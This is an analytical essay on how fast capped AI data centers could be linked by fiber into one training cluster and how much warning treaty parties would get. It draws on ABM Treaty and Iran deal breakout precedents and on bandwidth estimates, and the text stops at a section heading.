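# How quickly separately capped AI data centers could be linked into one training cluster, and how much warning others would get

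## What it means to join capped sites, and how breakout time is counted

Developers train the largest AI models in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Training is one very long calculation, and the number of arithmetic operations in it is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be. Because the chips are scarce, expensive and use a lot of electricity, they are easier to count and control than software, so several proposals for an international agreement on AI focus on them. One possible term of such an agreement is a per-site cap, which would limit the AI computing power that any one data center or campus may hold. A convenient unit for the limit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. No international agreement of this kind is in force.

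A per-site cap restricts what an owner can do at one site but doesn't limit how many sites the owner can have. A state or firm with several compliant sites could connect them by optical fiber into a joined cluster and train a single model across all of them. How well a cap would hold depends on how long that takes and how early other parties would notice. No one appears to have published an estimate of link-up time, the time from the decision to join sites until they can train together, for a treaty breakout. An estimate has to come from cases in which companies linked distant sites for commercial reasons.

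Linking separate sites is the obvious way around a cap because their owner has already done the slow work of building them and getting chips, as the agreement allows. According to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a new data center typically takes one to two years to build, and a very large one up to three. The best-known exception is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI completed in 122 days. Chips also take time to get. Meta, for example, waited six months for an expansion of 10,000. At finished sites, the chips are running and the power is connected, so only the network between the sites is missing.

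Companies also have a lawful reason to link sites, because one location may not be able to supply enough electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial facility uses, and expects companies to spread training over several locations in response. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a network of sites along 4,800 km of fiber that would together draw over 10 gigawatts. Companies have already linked sites on a smaller scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data center, though neither company has published the distances. A fiber link between two AI sites is therefore weak evidence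 of an intention to cheat.

The usual way to train across sites is data parallelism, in which each site independently trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. The sites periodically synchronize by exchanging their updates and combining them, so that all the copies match again. The link between sites has to carry only these updates, and low-communication training greatly reduces that traffic by synchronizing rarely.

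### Rules on sites and rules on clusters

Whether linking sites breaks an agreement depends on what the agreement caps. If it caps only individual sites, linking them is legal, and an owner can order the fiber openly, test it for years and call it a precaution against power shortages. If it caps networked clusters, meaning all the chips that can work together wherever they are, an inspector who finds a working link between two large sites has found a violation.

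Pure site caps are hard to find among published proposals. The closest is a provision from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would limit any unmonitored facility to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V chip consolidation* explains that big data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, as long as their government and an international agency monitor them, while owners of small holdings might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely. This policy would concentrate chips, whereas a per-site cap would scatter them. MIRI's full draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also regulates chip clusters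 rather than buildings.

Rules on clusters are more common. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would have chipmakers build the rule into the hardware. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose that any "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10^18 operations per second, roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* also proposes that each chip carry a list of the other chips it may communicate with and refuse all others. With these lists, a cheater could not use spare fiber to link two sites without also defeating the chips' security. Without them, whether the rule covers linked sites depends largely on what counts as "high-speed". A lawyer could argue that two campuses are separate clusters even if they train one model together by exchanging updates over a modest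 link every half hour.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to prioritize tracking chips over data centers, because distributed training will let many data centers act as one. They warn that holdings as small as 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. One remedy they favor is to restrict bandwidth. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves, but limit the group's outside connection to enough bandwidth for a finished model's text output and too little for training updates. They think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and physical access to the site, without access to anyone's code.

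A limit can also apply to the training run. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10^27 operations on everything that goes into a model's output, wherever the chips sit. The count includes any computation that could have changed the result, so dividing the work doesn't lower an owner's total. The natural way to cheat is still to split a run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers, none of them large enough to attract attention. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Other recent plans leave location out altogether. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would regulate what companies do with their computing power, for example by making them spend 70% of it on serving outside customers.

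Unlike all of these, a per-site cap does not rule out any particular model, because one compliant site can finish a run of any size given enough time. The cap limits only how fast a site can train, so linking sites lets an owner finish a run sooner.

### The parts of a long link

Each fiber is a strand of glass about as thick as a hair. Links normally use strands in pairs, one for each direction, and a long-distance cable may contain hundreds of strands. Digging the trench costs far more than the glass, so cable owners install more strands than they need at first. The spare strands are called dark fiber because no equipment is sending light through them.

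A transponder at each end of the link turns the data signal into light of one exact color and turns arriving light back into a data signal. A single pair of strands can carry dozens of colors at once, each an independent channel, so an owner can add capacity to a lit fiber by adding transponders, without digging. Because light fades as it travels, a link longer than roughly 100 km needs amplifier sites, which are huts or cabinets about every 80 km, each with its own power supply. Inside the data centers, switches pass traffic between the transponders and the network that connects the chips. The last component is training software that divides the data, times the synchronization and keeps the run going when a link fails.

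An owner who wants such a link can get it by three routes, which differ in how many of these parts already work.

- **Spare fiber.** The owner buys or leases dark strands and lights them, which means transponders at both ends and, on a long route, equipment in the amplifier huts. Kryś and colleagues point to the large stock of unused fiber across the United States as the likely means of long-distance training.
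- **Leased wavelengths.** A carrier that already runs a lit fiber rents out one or more channels, often of 100 to 800 gigabits per second each. The carrier supplies the amplifiers and usually the long-distance transponders, and it knows both addresses.
- **New cable.** Where no fiber runs, or too little, someone has to obtain permits and rights of way, dig, and build the huts before any of the other work can begin.

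Projects often mix the routes. A carrier's cable may cover nearly all the distance but pass several kilometers from the data center's fence. The time it takes to dig that short stretch can then determine when the whole link is ready.

### The arithmetic of breakout

Breakout time is the time from the decision to break a limit until the forbidden result exists. Here the result is a trained model, so breakout time is link-up time plus training time. Link-up time lasts until the sites can train together, and includes ordering, installation, testing and software work.

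Suppose an owner has four sites, each at its cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of this size are large but no longer exceptional. According to Epoch AI, Colossus became the world's largest AI data center at that size in September 2024, but by late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000. Epoch AI also lists four Google sites in eastern Nebraska and just across the Iowa border at between 80,000 and 140,000 each in the first half of 2026.

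An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% of the peak rate is a reasonable figure for what they achieve. One site then delivers

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

A run of 10^27 operations, Aguirre's ceiling, takes one site 2.5 × 10^7 seconds at that rate, or about 289 days. Four sites that work together as efficiently as one finish it in about 72 days, which is 217 days sooner. If linking the sites takes longer than those 217 days, the owner would finish sooner by starting the run at a single site on the first day.

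The general rule follows directly. Let T1 be the training time at one site, N the number of equal sites and L the link-up time. Joining saves time only if L + T1/N is less than T1, that is, if

L < T1 × (1 − 1/N).

The right-hand side is the break-even link-up time. For the 289-day run it is 145 days with two sites, 217 with four and 260 with ten, and it never reaches 289 however many sites the owner adds. New cable that takes a year to lay is therefore no help with this run. Larger runs are more forgiving, because the break-even time grows in step with the work:

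| Size of run (operations) | One site | Four joined sites | Break-even link-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 7 days | 22 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | 87 days | 22 days | 65 days |
| 10^27 | 289 days | 72 days | 217 days |
| 10^28 | 7.9 years | 2.0 years | 5.9 years |

In the last row, the owner has little choice but to link the sites. Nobody is likely to wait eight years for a model, and even a slow link-up saves several times as much time as it takes.

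A real owner could depart from the calculation's assumptions in either direction. Distance may make the joined cluster less efficient. If it works at 90% of the single-site rate, four sites do the work of 3.6, the run takes 80 days, and the break-even time falls to 209 days. Epoch AI's sketch of a multi-site run assumes a 30% rate of use, which would make every time in the table a third longer.

More important, the formula applies to an owner who waits for the link before starting the run. An owner could instead start at one site on the first day and add the others later, finishing after L + (T1 − L)/N. With a 90-day link-up, this would produce the model on day 140 instead of day 162. Even with a 217-day link-up, for which the simple formula gives no time saved, the owner would finish on day 235, almost eight weeks sooner than with a single site. Enlarging a cluster mid-run requires some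 changes to the training settings but is not a major obstacle. The break-even time is best read as the point beyond which linking is no longer worth much, and a cautious treaty designer would not treat it as a hard limit.

The type of rule makes a bigger difference. If the agreement caps only individual sites, the owner may have finished the link years before deciding to misuse it. In that case, link-up time is zero and breakout takes 72 days.

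Warning time matters most to the other parties. It is the part of breakout time that remains after they detect the move. The patient owner in the earlier example needs 90 days to link the sites and 162 days in all. If the other parties learn of the plan on day 60, perhaps from an order for transponders, they have 102 days to respond. If they notice only after the sites have trained together for a month, on day 120, they have 42 days.

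### Runs that a cap does not touch

The cap in the first row of the table hardly constrains training. A single site of 100,000 H100-equivalents finishes a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and linking four of them would save at most three weeks, minus the time needed to link them. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 still took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

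*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that the disclosed figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, and calls it bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for the strongest models having used more, and guessed that a frontier run on 2027 hardware would need something like 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That run would take 434 days at one capped site and 109 at four, with a break-even time of about 325 days. If his guess is about right, a cap of 100,000 would constrain the next generation of frontier models but do almost nothing about copies of the current generation.

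A lower cap also slows smaller runs. A cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would stretch a run of 10^26 operations to 289 days at one site. At MIRI's cap of 16, the same run would take one site almost 500 years, and finishing it in 289 days would require linking 625 sites, each too small to hold a very large model comfortably. A lower cap therefore gives owners more reason to link sites, but it also makes linking more work, because the number of connections grows with the number of sites.

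### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal that appeared in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between the American and Chinese presidents, would write breakout time into an AI agreement for a different purpose. It would define an AI pause by the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. Dangerous capabilities are those that let AI improve itself with no human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb, but its target is a breakout time of at least two to three years.

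The proposal calls for such a long period partly because each new AI model helps its makers build the next, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does nothing to speed up enrichment of the other half. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should therefore go faster than the fifth before it, so even if AI at the threshold looks safe, disaster may be only a short step away. Forecasts of that last stretch are also poor. Because governments and institutions react slowly, the proposal seeks a real margin of at least one year. It aims for three years so that there would still be one if the estimate proved three times too long; with a one-year target, the same error would leave four months. By the proposal's estimate, fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing AI at its present level would not meet the three-year target. Developers would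 have to destroy some of their most advanced models, and the authorities would lower the threshold again whenever better algorithms leaked out.

The proposal concerns capabilities and does not cover links between sites. It does treat limiting chips as a second way to control breakout time, since a pause with a stronger permitted model and a limit of N chips might give the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and a limit of 2N. That trade works only if the limit covers all the chips an owner can use in one training run. If each site had its own limit of N, an owner with four linked sites could use 4N.

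The two measures of time differ because nobody knows how many operations separate today's models from a dangerous one. If the number were 10^27, a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site would fall well short of the target. One site would need 289 days, less than even the one-year margin, and four sites already linked would need 72. For those four sites to need two years, the cap would have to be about 10,000 per site.

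## How the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal bought warning time

Negotiators have designed limits around breakout time since at least the early 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, as did Iran and six world powers in their 2015 nuclear deal. In both cases, negotiators looked for the part of the forbidden project that took longest to produce and limited it most tightly.

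### Two defended areas, far apart

An anti-ballistic missile system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. Each superpower feared that the other would no longer be deterred from attacking if it could protect its whole territory. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) therefore prohibited national missile defenses and any groundwork for them. It still let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area had a radius of 150 km and could hold up to 100 interceptor missiles on 100 launchers.

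The two delegations set the minimum distance in side agreements they initialed on the day the treaty was signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces them. The centers of a country's two missile-defense areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart, which left at least 1,000 km between their edges. An introduction to the treaty, the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, explains that the distance was meant to prevent an effective defense of a whole region, or the beginnings of a national one. Because an interceptor can protect only what lies within its reach, two sites would have had to be close together to jointly cover one large region.

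The agreed statement gives no reason for choosing 1,300 km. The distance did not constrain the United States, since the American silo site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, is about 1,900 km from Washington. In 1974 a protocol cut the allowance to one area per country, leaving no second area for the rule to apply to. The treaty is a precedent for a minimum distance between sites, but the rule was never tested because neither country ever had two working areas.

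### Why the treaty singled out large radars

A missile defense also needs radars to find incoming warheads and guide the interceptors. Interceptors are fairly small and come from factories. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* pointed out in March 1985 that nobody could know how many were in storage without visiting the storage sites. The treaty provided for no such visits. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to hide anything from the other side's satellites. The limit of 100 interceptors applied only to those at launch sites.

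Large radars suited this kind of verification much better, because they are enormous buildings that take years to finish. Even inside the permitted areas, the treaty limited the number or location of radars. Around the capital, a country could put radars only in six circles, each no more than 3 km across. Around the silos, it could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones.

Elsewhere, the agreed statements prohibited phased-array radars whose average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters exceeded three million. These radars steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. A 30-kilowatt radar with a 100-square-meter antenna would just reach the limit. The statements made exceptions for radars used at test ranges, to track objects in space, to verify treaties or to give early warning of an attack.

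Early-warning radars were a difficult exception because both countries needed them, but a radar that can detect incoming warheads might also help to shoot them down. The treaty therefore allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they would cover little of the interior that a national missile defense had to protect. Each country could check a radar's location and direction from photographs, without having to establish what its owner intended to do with it.

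Limiting the component that was slow to build would have achieved little if a faster substitute had been available. The ABM Treaty also banned developing or testing mobile systems, which need little site preparation, and launchers that could reload rapidly.

Sixteen years later, the Pentagon still worried about a fast substitute. In late 1988, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci* forwarded to the White House a report that called large radars the "long lead-time element" of a national defense. The report warned that the Soviet Union had spent about two decades on a rapidly deployable system whose first sites could be ready about two months after construction began. With the large radars already in place, the rest of a breakout might give little or no warning. American intelligence agencies agreed that the radars could technically support such a system, but disagreed about whether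 the Soviet Union would build one that depended on them.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

By then the two governments had been arguing for five years about one radar. The Soviet government approved it in September 1979, according to Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). It was one of a new series of early-warning radars and would have closed a gap in coverage toward the northeast. To comply with the treaty, the Soviet Union would have had to build one or even two radars in the remote northeast of Siberia, at much higher cost. Instead, it chose a site near Krasnoyarsk, about 740 km from the nearest border, and pointed the radar across its own territory.

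An American satellite first detected the construction in July 1983, almost four years after the approval. The Los Angeles Times attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. The United States raised the matter that fall in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had set up for such disputes. In January 1984 President Reagan included the radar in a report to Congress on seven concerns about Soviet compliance (summarized in Reagan Library, 1984).

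Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* also describes their countercharge that new American radars in Texas and Georgia covered much of the United States and could serve a nationwide missile defense. Time thought the charge was weak because those radars were on the country's edge, as the treaty required.

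Americans disagreed about what the Krasnoyarsk radar was for. About twenty senators told Reagan in 1988 that it was probably meant to direct interceptors, because the inland site gave at least six minutes less warning and was near important missile bases. But the radar's planned operating frequency was reportedly poorly suited to guiding interceptors. Members of a congressional team that the Soviet Union allowed to inspect the radar in September 1987 found a shoddy building with ordinary windows, no protection against nuclear blast and an outside power supply. It was most likely an early-warning radar in the wrong place. Its purpose mattered less than it otherwise would have, because its location violated the treaty either way.

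The outside of the radar appeared complete in 1986, according to a March 1987 presidential statement (Reagan Library, 1987). By December 1986 Soviet officials were acknowledging the violation among themselves, and in October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988, but White House staff were already discussing it in July 1988. That same month, the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. It dropped all conditions in September 1989, and on October 23 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation.

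The United States thus took 46 months to notice the radar and another 75 to get an admission, but the radar never operated. Press estimates in the 1980s put its completion between 1987 and 1989, so the satellite gave at least three and a half years of warning. Two sister radars that the Soviet government ordered in 1975 did not start operating until 1984 and 1985, five years behind schedule. When a component takes that long to build, the other side can miss the first several years of work and still have time to respond.

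It is less clear that the United States knew how to use the warning time. In July 1988, Colin Powell gave Reagan a staff paper (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*) on whether to declare the radar a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. Experts from all the agencies agreed that the radar ban was essential because radars take years to build, which gives warning. Most thought that the work already done had used up some of that warning. But Reagan's advisers were split on the declaration, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Carlucci thought every military response had drawbacks and little military value. The strongest pressure came from Reagan's refusal to conclude new arms treaties until the radar was gone. The United States also insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the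 radar, because keeping a half-finished one would have left the Soviets permanently closer to a national missile defense.

Components that once took years to build can become much faster to build. *Russia Begins Construction of New Anti-Missile Radar* (The Moscow Times, 2013) quotes a Russian defense official as saying that the country could now assemble a large early-warning radar from standard container-sized modules in 12 to 18 months. Earlier types had taken five to nine years. If Soviet engineers had worked that fast in 1979, the Krasnoyarsk radar could have been running for more than two years before the satellite found it.

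### One year to a bomb's worth of uranium

The Iran deal limited enriched uranium as well as the centrifuges that produce it. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share a little at a time by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Under the deal, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Building a working weapon would take longer. In April 2015 the White House put breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

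The estimate depends mainly on how many centrifuges are running, how good they are and what material goes into them. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers about 0.9 units a year. Making one bomb's worth takes about 5,000 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from uranium already enriched to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors. Before the deal, Iran had more than enough low-enriched uranium to start from and was running about 10,000 centrifuges:

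1,500 ÷ (10,000 × 0.9) = 0.17 years, or two months.

The deal reduced the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060, all of them IR-1s. It capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, counted as uranium gas. One bomb would take about 1,200 kg of that gas, so Iran could have made only a quarter of the material from its stock and would have had to start from natural uranium for the rest:

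(¼ × 1,500 + ¾ × 5,000) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) = 0.91 years, or 11 months.

Rearranging the pipes between centrifuges would also have taken some time, which brings the result close to the official estimate of one year. Official models were more detailed, but this simple calculation shows why the stock of enriched uranium mattered as much as the centrifuges. If Iran had kept its old stock, it would have needed only about four months with 5,060 centrifuges.

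Starting with more highly enriched uranium shortens the time much further, because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. The following times are for 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges with an ample supply of each starting material, and exclude time for rearranging equipment.

| Starting material | Work left for one bomb (units) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,000 | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 1,500 | 4 months |
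| Enriched to 20% | 290 | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 60 | 5 days |

Inspections had to be frequent enough to catch a one-year breakout with most of the year left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, could visit the main enrichment plant daily and used electronic instruments to monitor enrichment there. If the IAEA suspected activity at an undeclared site and requested access, Iran could dispute the request for up to 24 days, or about 7% of the year.

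The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps. It passed the 300 kg cap in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April, while installing better centrifuges. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. By then, the 24-day access procedure would have taken twice as long as the breakout. Shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran had over 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

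### What one number leaves out

Critics of the deal objected that the one-year figure assumed Iran would enrich uranium for a bomb at sites that inspectors already watched. Iran had kept both of its enrichment plants secret, Natanz until 2002 and Fordow until 2009, and a third secret plant could have produced enough uranium for a bomb without affecting the official estimate. The figure could also shrink without any violation, because the limits on centrifuge numbers were due to loosen after ten years and the cap on the uranium stock was due to end after fifteen. In the meantime, Iran could do some research on better centrifuges.

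Defenders answered the first point by noting that the IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its production of key centrifuge parts for 20. A secret plant would therefore also have needed secret sources of uranium and centrifuges, and Iran would have risked discovery at every stage. On the second point, they argued that a delay of a decade or more was worth having and that much of the monitoring would outlast the limits.

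The Iran deal guarded well against secret plants as long as inspectors had their access. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making. From then on, the official estimate covered less of what Iran might be able to do. The deal guarded less well against gradual erosion of its limits. Most of Iran's steps after 2018 were public, and the IAEA reported them, but no single step was large enough to bring the limits back.

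### Two questions to ask of a fiber link

The large radars limited by the ABM Treaty took years to build and were visible from space. Under the Iran deal, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and inspectors could have detected the work with their instruments. For capped AI sites, warning time likewise depends on which component takes longest to obtain and whether others can see the owner obtaining it.

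An owner of several capped sites already has the buildings, power supply and chips, which take the longest to get. This resembles the situation the Pentagon feared in 1988, in which the large radars were finished and only the parts that could be built quickly were missing. Any warning has to come from the link itself, so the cases of real links need to show which part of a link takes longest and who learns that it has been ordered.

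The comparison fails in an important respect, because telephone companies, banks and cloud providers routinely buy fiber capacity and transponders. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to buy thousands of centrifuges or build a ten-story radar, so discovering either is alarming in itself. But an observer could see every step of a link-up between data centers without recognizing it, and governments could not restrict the parts as they do centrifuge components without disrupting ordinary communications.

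Distance is also less of a barrier between AI sites. The ABM Treaty's 1,300 km rule relied on the limited reach of interceptors, which cables between sites could not extend. Two AI sites that far apart can still exchange data if fiber and amplifiers connect them.

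## How much capacity the links need, from a design for 23 sites

How quickly an owner can get a fiber link depends largely on how much data it has to carry. A carrier may be able to rent out a few hundred gigabits per second as a standard product, but ten thousand times as much could require digging a new trench. Epoch AI's October 2025 design for a 10-gigawatt network gives a detailed public estimate of the capacity very large training runs would need. It spreads one run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, and was designed to address power shortages rather than with treaties in mind.

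Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips and perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, 50 times Aguirre's proposed ceiling. The smallest site would have about 110,000 chips, each considerably faster than an H100, so all 23 sites would exceed the cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier examples. The design is therefore best read as an upper bound on what a link might have to carry.

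### One step of training

A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. Epoch AI assumes 72 trillion of them and 2,000 trillion tokens of training text, a token being a word or part of a word. With data parallelism, every site holds all 72 trillion parameters, and each step of the run goes as follows:

1. The sites divide a batch of text among themselves in proportion to their computing power.
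2. Each site runs its share through its own copy of the model and calculates a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter, showing which way to change that parameter to improve the model's predictions.
3. The sites synchronize by exchanging their gradients and combining them.
4. Every site applies the combined gradient to its copy before the next batch begins.

The sites combine their gradients by passing data around a ring, so none has to send its gradient to all 22 others. Each site cuts its gradient into 23 pieces, which travel in both directions. Each site adds its own numbers to the pieces that reach it, and the finished totals then travel on until every site has them. The traffic between two neighbors is about one copy of the model in each direction, and adding more sites hardly changes it.

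Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size extra text barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI puts the useful limit for this run at 1.1 billion tokens per batch, extrapolating from published experiments. At that size the run takes 1.8 million steps, so each step can last about 5 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows synchronization to take 5% of that, or 250 milliseconds, which would lengthen the run by at most five days. This estimate is cautious because a site can start sending the first parts of a gradient while still calculating the rest.

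The time for one exchange is roughly

synchronization time = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ link capacity + travel time.

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. With 16 bits per parameter and a capacity of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbors, the result is

(72 × 10^12 × 16) ÷ (6 × 10^15) + 0.024 = 0.22 seconds,

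just inside the limit. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries about a thirtieth as much. Travel accounts for only a ninth of the 0.22 seconds, so at this scale capacity is much harder to provide than closeness.

The method has worked between two real sites on a far smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, with about 1,500 chips in each, and reached over 96% of the speed of a single site.

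### What the network would cost

One pair of strands can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51.2 terabits per second, so 6 petabits per second takes about 120 pairs. Epoch AI estimates that burying cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the cable itself $6,700 per kilometer, which comes to $290 million for 4,800 km. Each site would also need about 240 large switches at roughly $20,000 apiece, adding $120 million across all the sites. The total is $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers. The chips and their racks would cost another $150 billion.

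That total is too low, because it includes no transponders. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels with a transponder at both ends, so the ring's 23 links would need 345,000 transponders. Even at an assumed $5,000 each, these would cost $1.7 billion, four times the whole estimate. Epoch AI also leaves out amplifiers, which it says would add at most $5 million. The real figure is probably much higher, because $5 million is only about $80,000 for each of some 60 huts, and each hut would have to amplify light in 240 strands.

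Epoch AI's conclusion holds despite these corrections, since a network costing several billion dollars would still be cheap next to the data centers. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from linking sites. The number of parts matters more for a breakout, since manufacturers would need time to fill an order for 345,000 transponders and would certainly notice it. The chip racks wouldn't need any new network ports. The existing ports at the smallest site have a combined capacity of about 44 petabits per second, more than enough for two links of 6 petabits per second each.

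### A smaller breakout

An owner of a few capped sites would train a much smaller model. Two trillion parameters is a reasonable size to consider, since that was the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model for which Epoch AI knew the details of training. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange sends 32 terabits in each direction. This takes 0.3 seconds at 100 terabits per second, 8 seconds over ten leased wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second each, and 80 seconds over one. Travel time adds 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km, which is too little to matter here.

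Whether 8 seconds is a long time depends on how long the sites take to process a batch. In the earlier example, four sites share a training run of 10^27 operations. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, so a two-trillion-parameter model would train on 83 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, which gives about 220 million tokens per batch here. The run then has about 370,000 steps of 17 seconds each. The table shows the delay if the chips sit idle during every exchange.

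| Link capacity | Time per exchange | Added to the 72-day run | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terabits per second | 0.3 seconds | 1 day | Two pairs of spare strands |
| 4 terabits per second | 8 seconds | 34 days | Ten leased wavelengths |
| 0.4 terabits per second | 80 seconds | 340 days | One leased wavelength |

With ten wavelengths, the run takes about 106 days, still far less than the 289 days one site would need. The break-even link-up time falls from 217 days to 183, so an owner who could rent the wavelengths in three months would still finish well before a single site could. With a single wavelength, the run takes over 400 days, so the owner would do better to leave the sites unconnected.

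These delays would add proportionally more time to the training of a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, as most recent large models do. The sites would finish each batch sooner but would still have to exchange updates for every parameter. If the model used 288 billion of its two trillion parameters for each token, as Behemoth does, a step would take about 6 seconds, and an 8-second exchange would more than double the length of the run. Overlapping the exchange with the calculation would recover some of the lost time.

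The smaller model makes all three routes possible. Epoch AI's ring would take up most of a 288-strand cable all the way around, and few cable owners are likely to have that many strands to spare, so it would almost certainly need new cable. A link of 100 terabits per second needs only two pairs of strands and about 250 transponders, besides any amplifiers. Two sites in Georgia already have such a link. DriveNets, one of its suppliers, says it carries 111.2 terabits per second over 83 km of dark fiber. For 4 terabits per second, the owner could buy capacity from a carrier. New cable would be needed only where existing cable doesn't reach.

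### Training that rarely synchronizes

All of these figures assume that the sites synchronize after every batch. If they can synchronize much less often, a large data center's existing connections may be enough. The sites would then need almost no new capacity, and link-up time would fall toward zero. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on the time needed to add fiber links for warning.

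The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts from the same model, trains alone for a set number of steps, and then sends the difference between its new parameters and the ones it started with. The sites average these differences and use the average as a single large gradient to update the shared model, from which they all start the next round. Total traffic is inversely proportional to the number of steps between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that the original experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

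Later versions reduced the traffic further. The sites can send one part of the model at a time while they continue training, so the chips don't have to wait. They can also round off the updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%.

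For the two-trillion-parameter model, synchronizing every 30 steps would leave more than eight minutes between exchanges. If the chips waited during each exchange, a single 400-gigabit wavelength would add about 11 days to the run instead of 340. Sending 4-bit numbers would cut that to three days. If the sites also kept training during the exchanges, they would need an average of about 16 gigabits per second. A site with 100,000 chips may well have that much already if it serves customers or takes in large amounts of data.

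### How good the resulting models are

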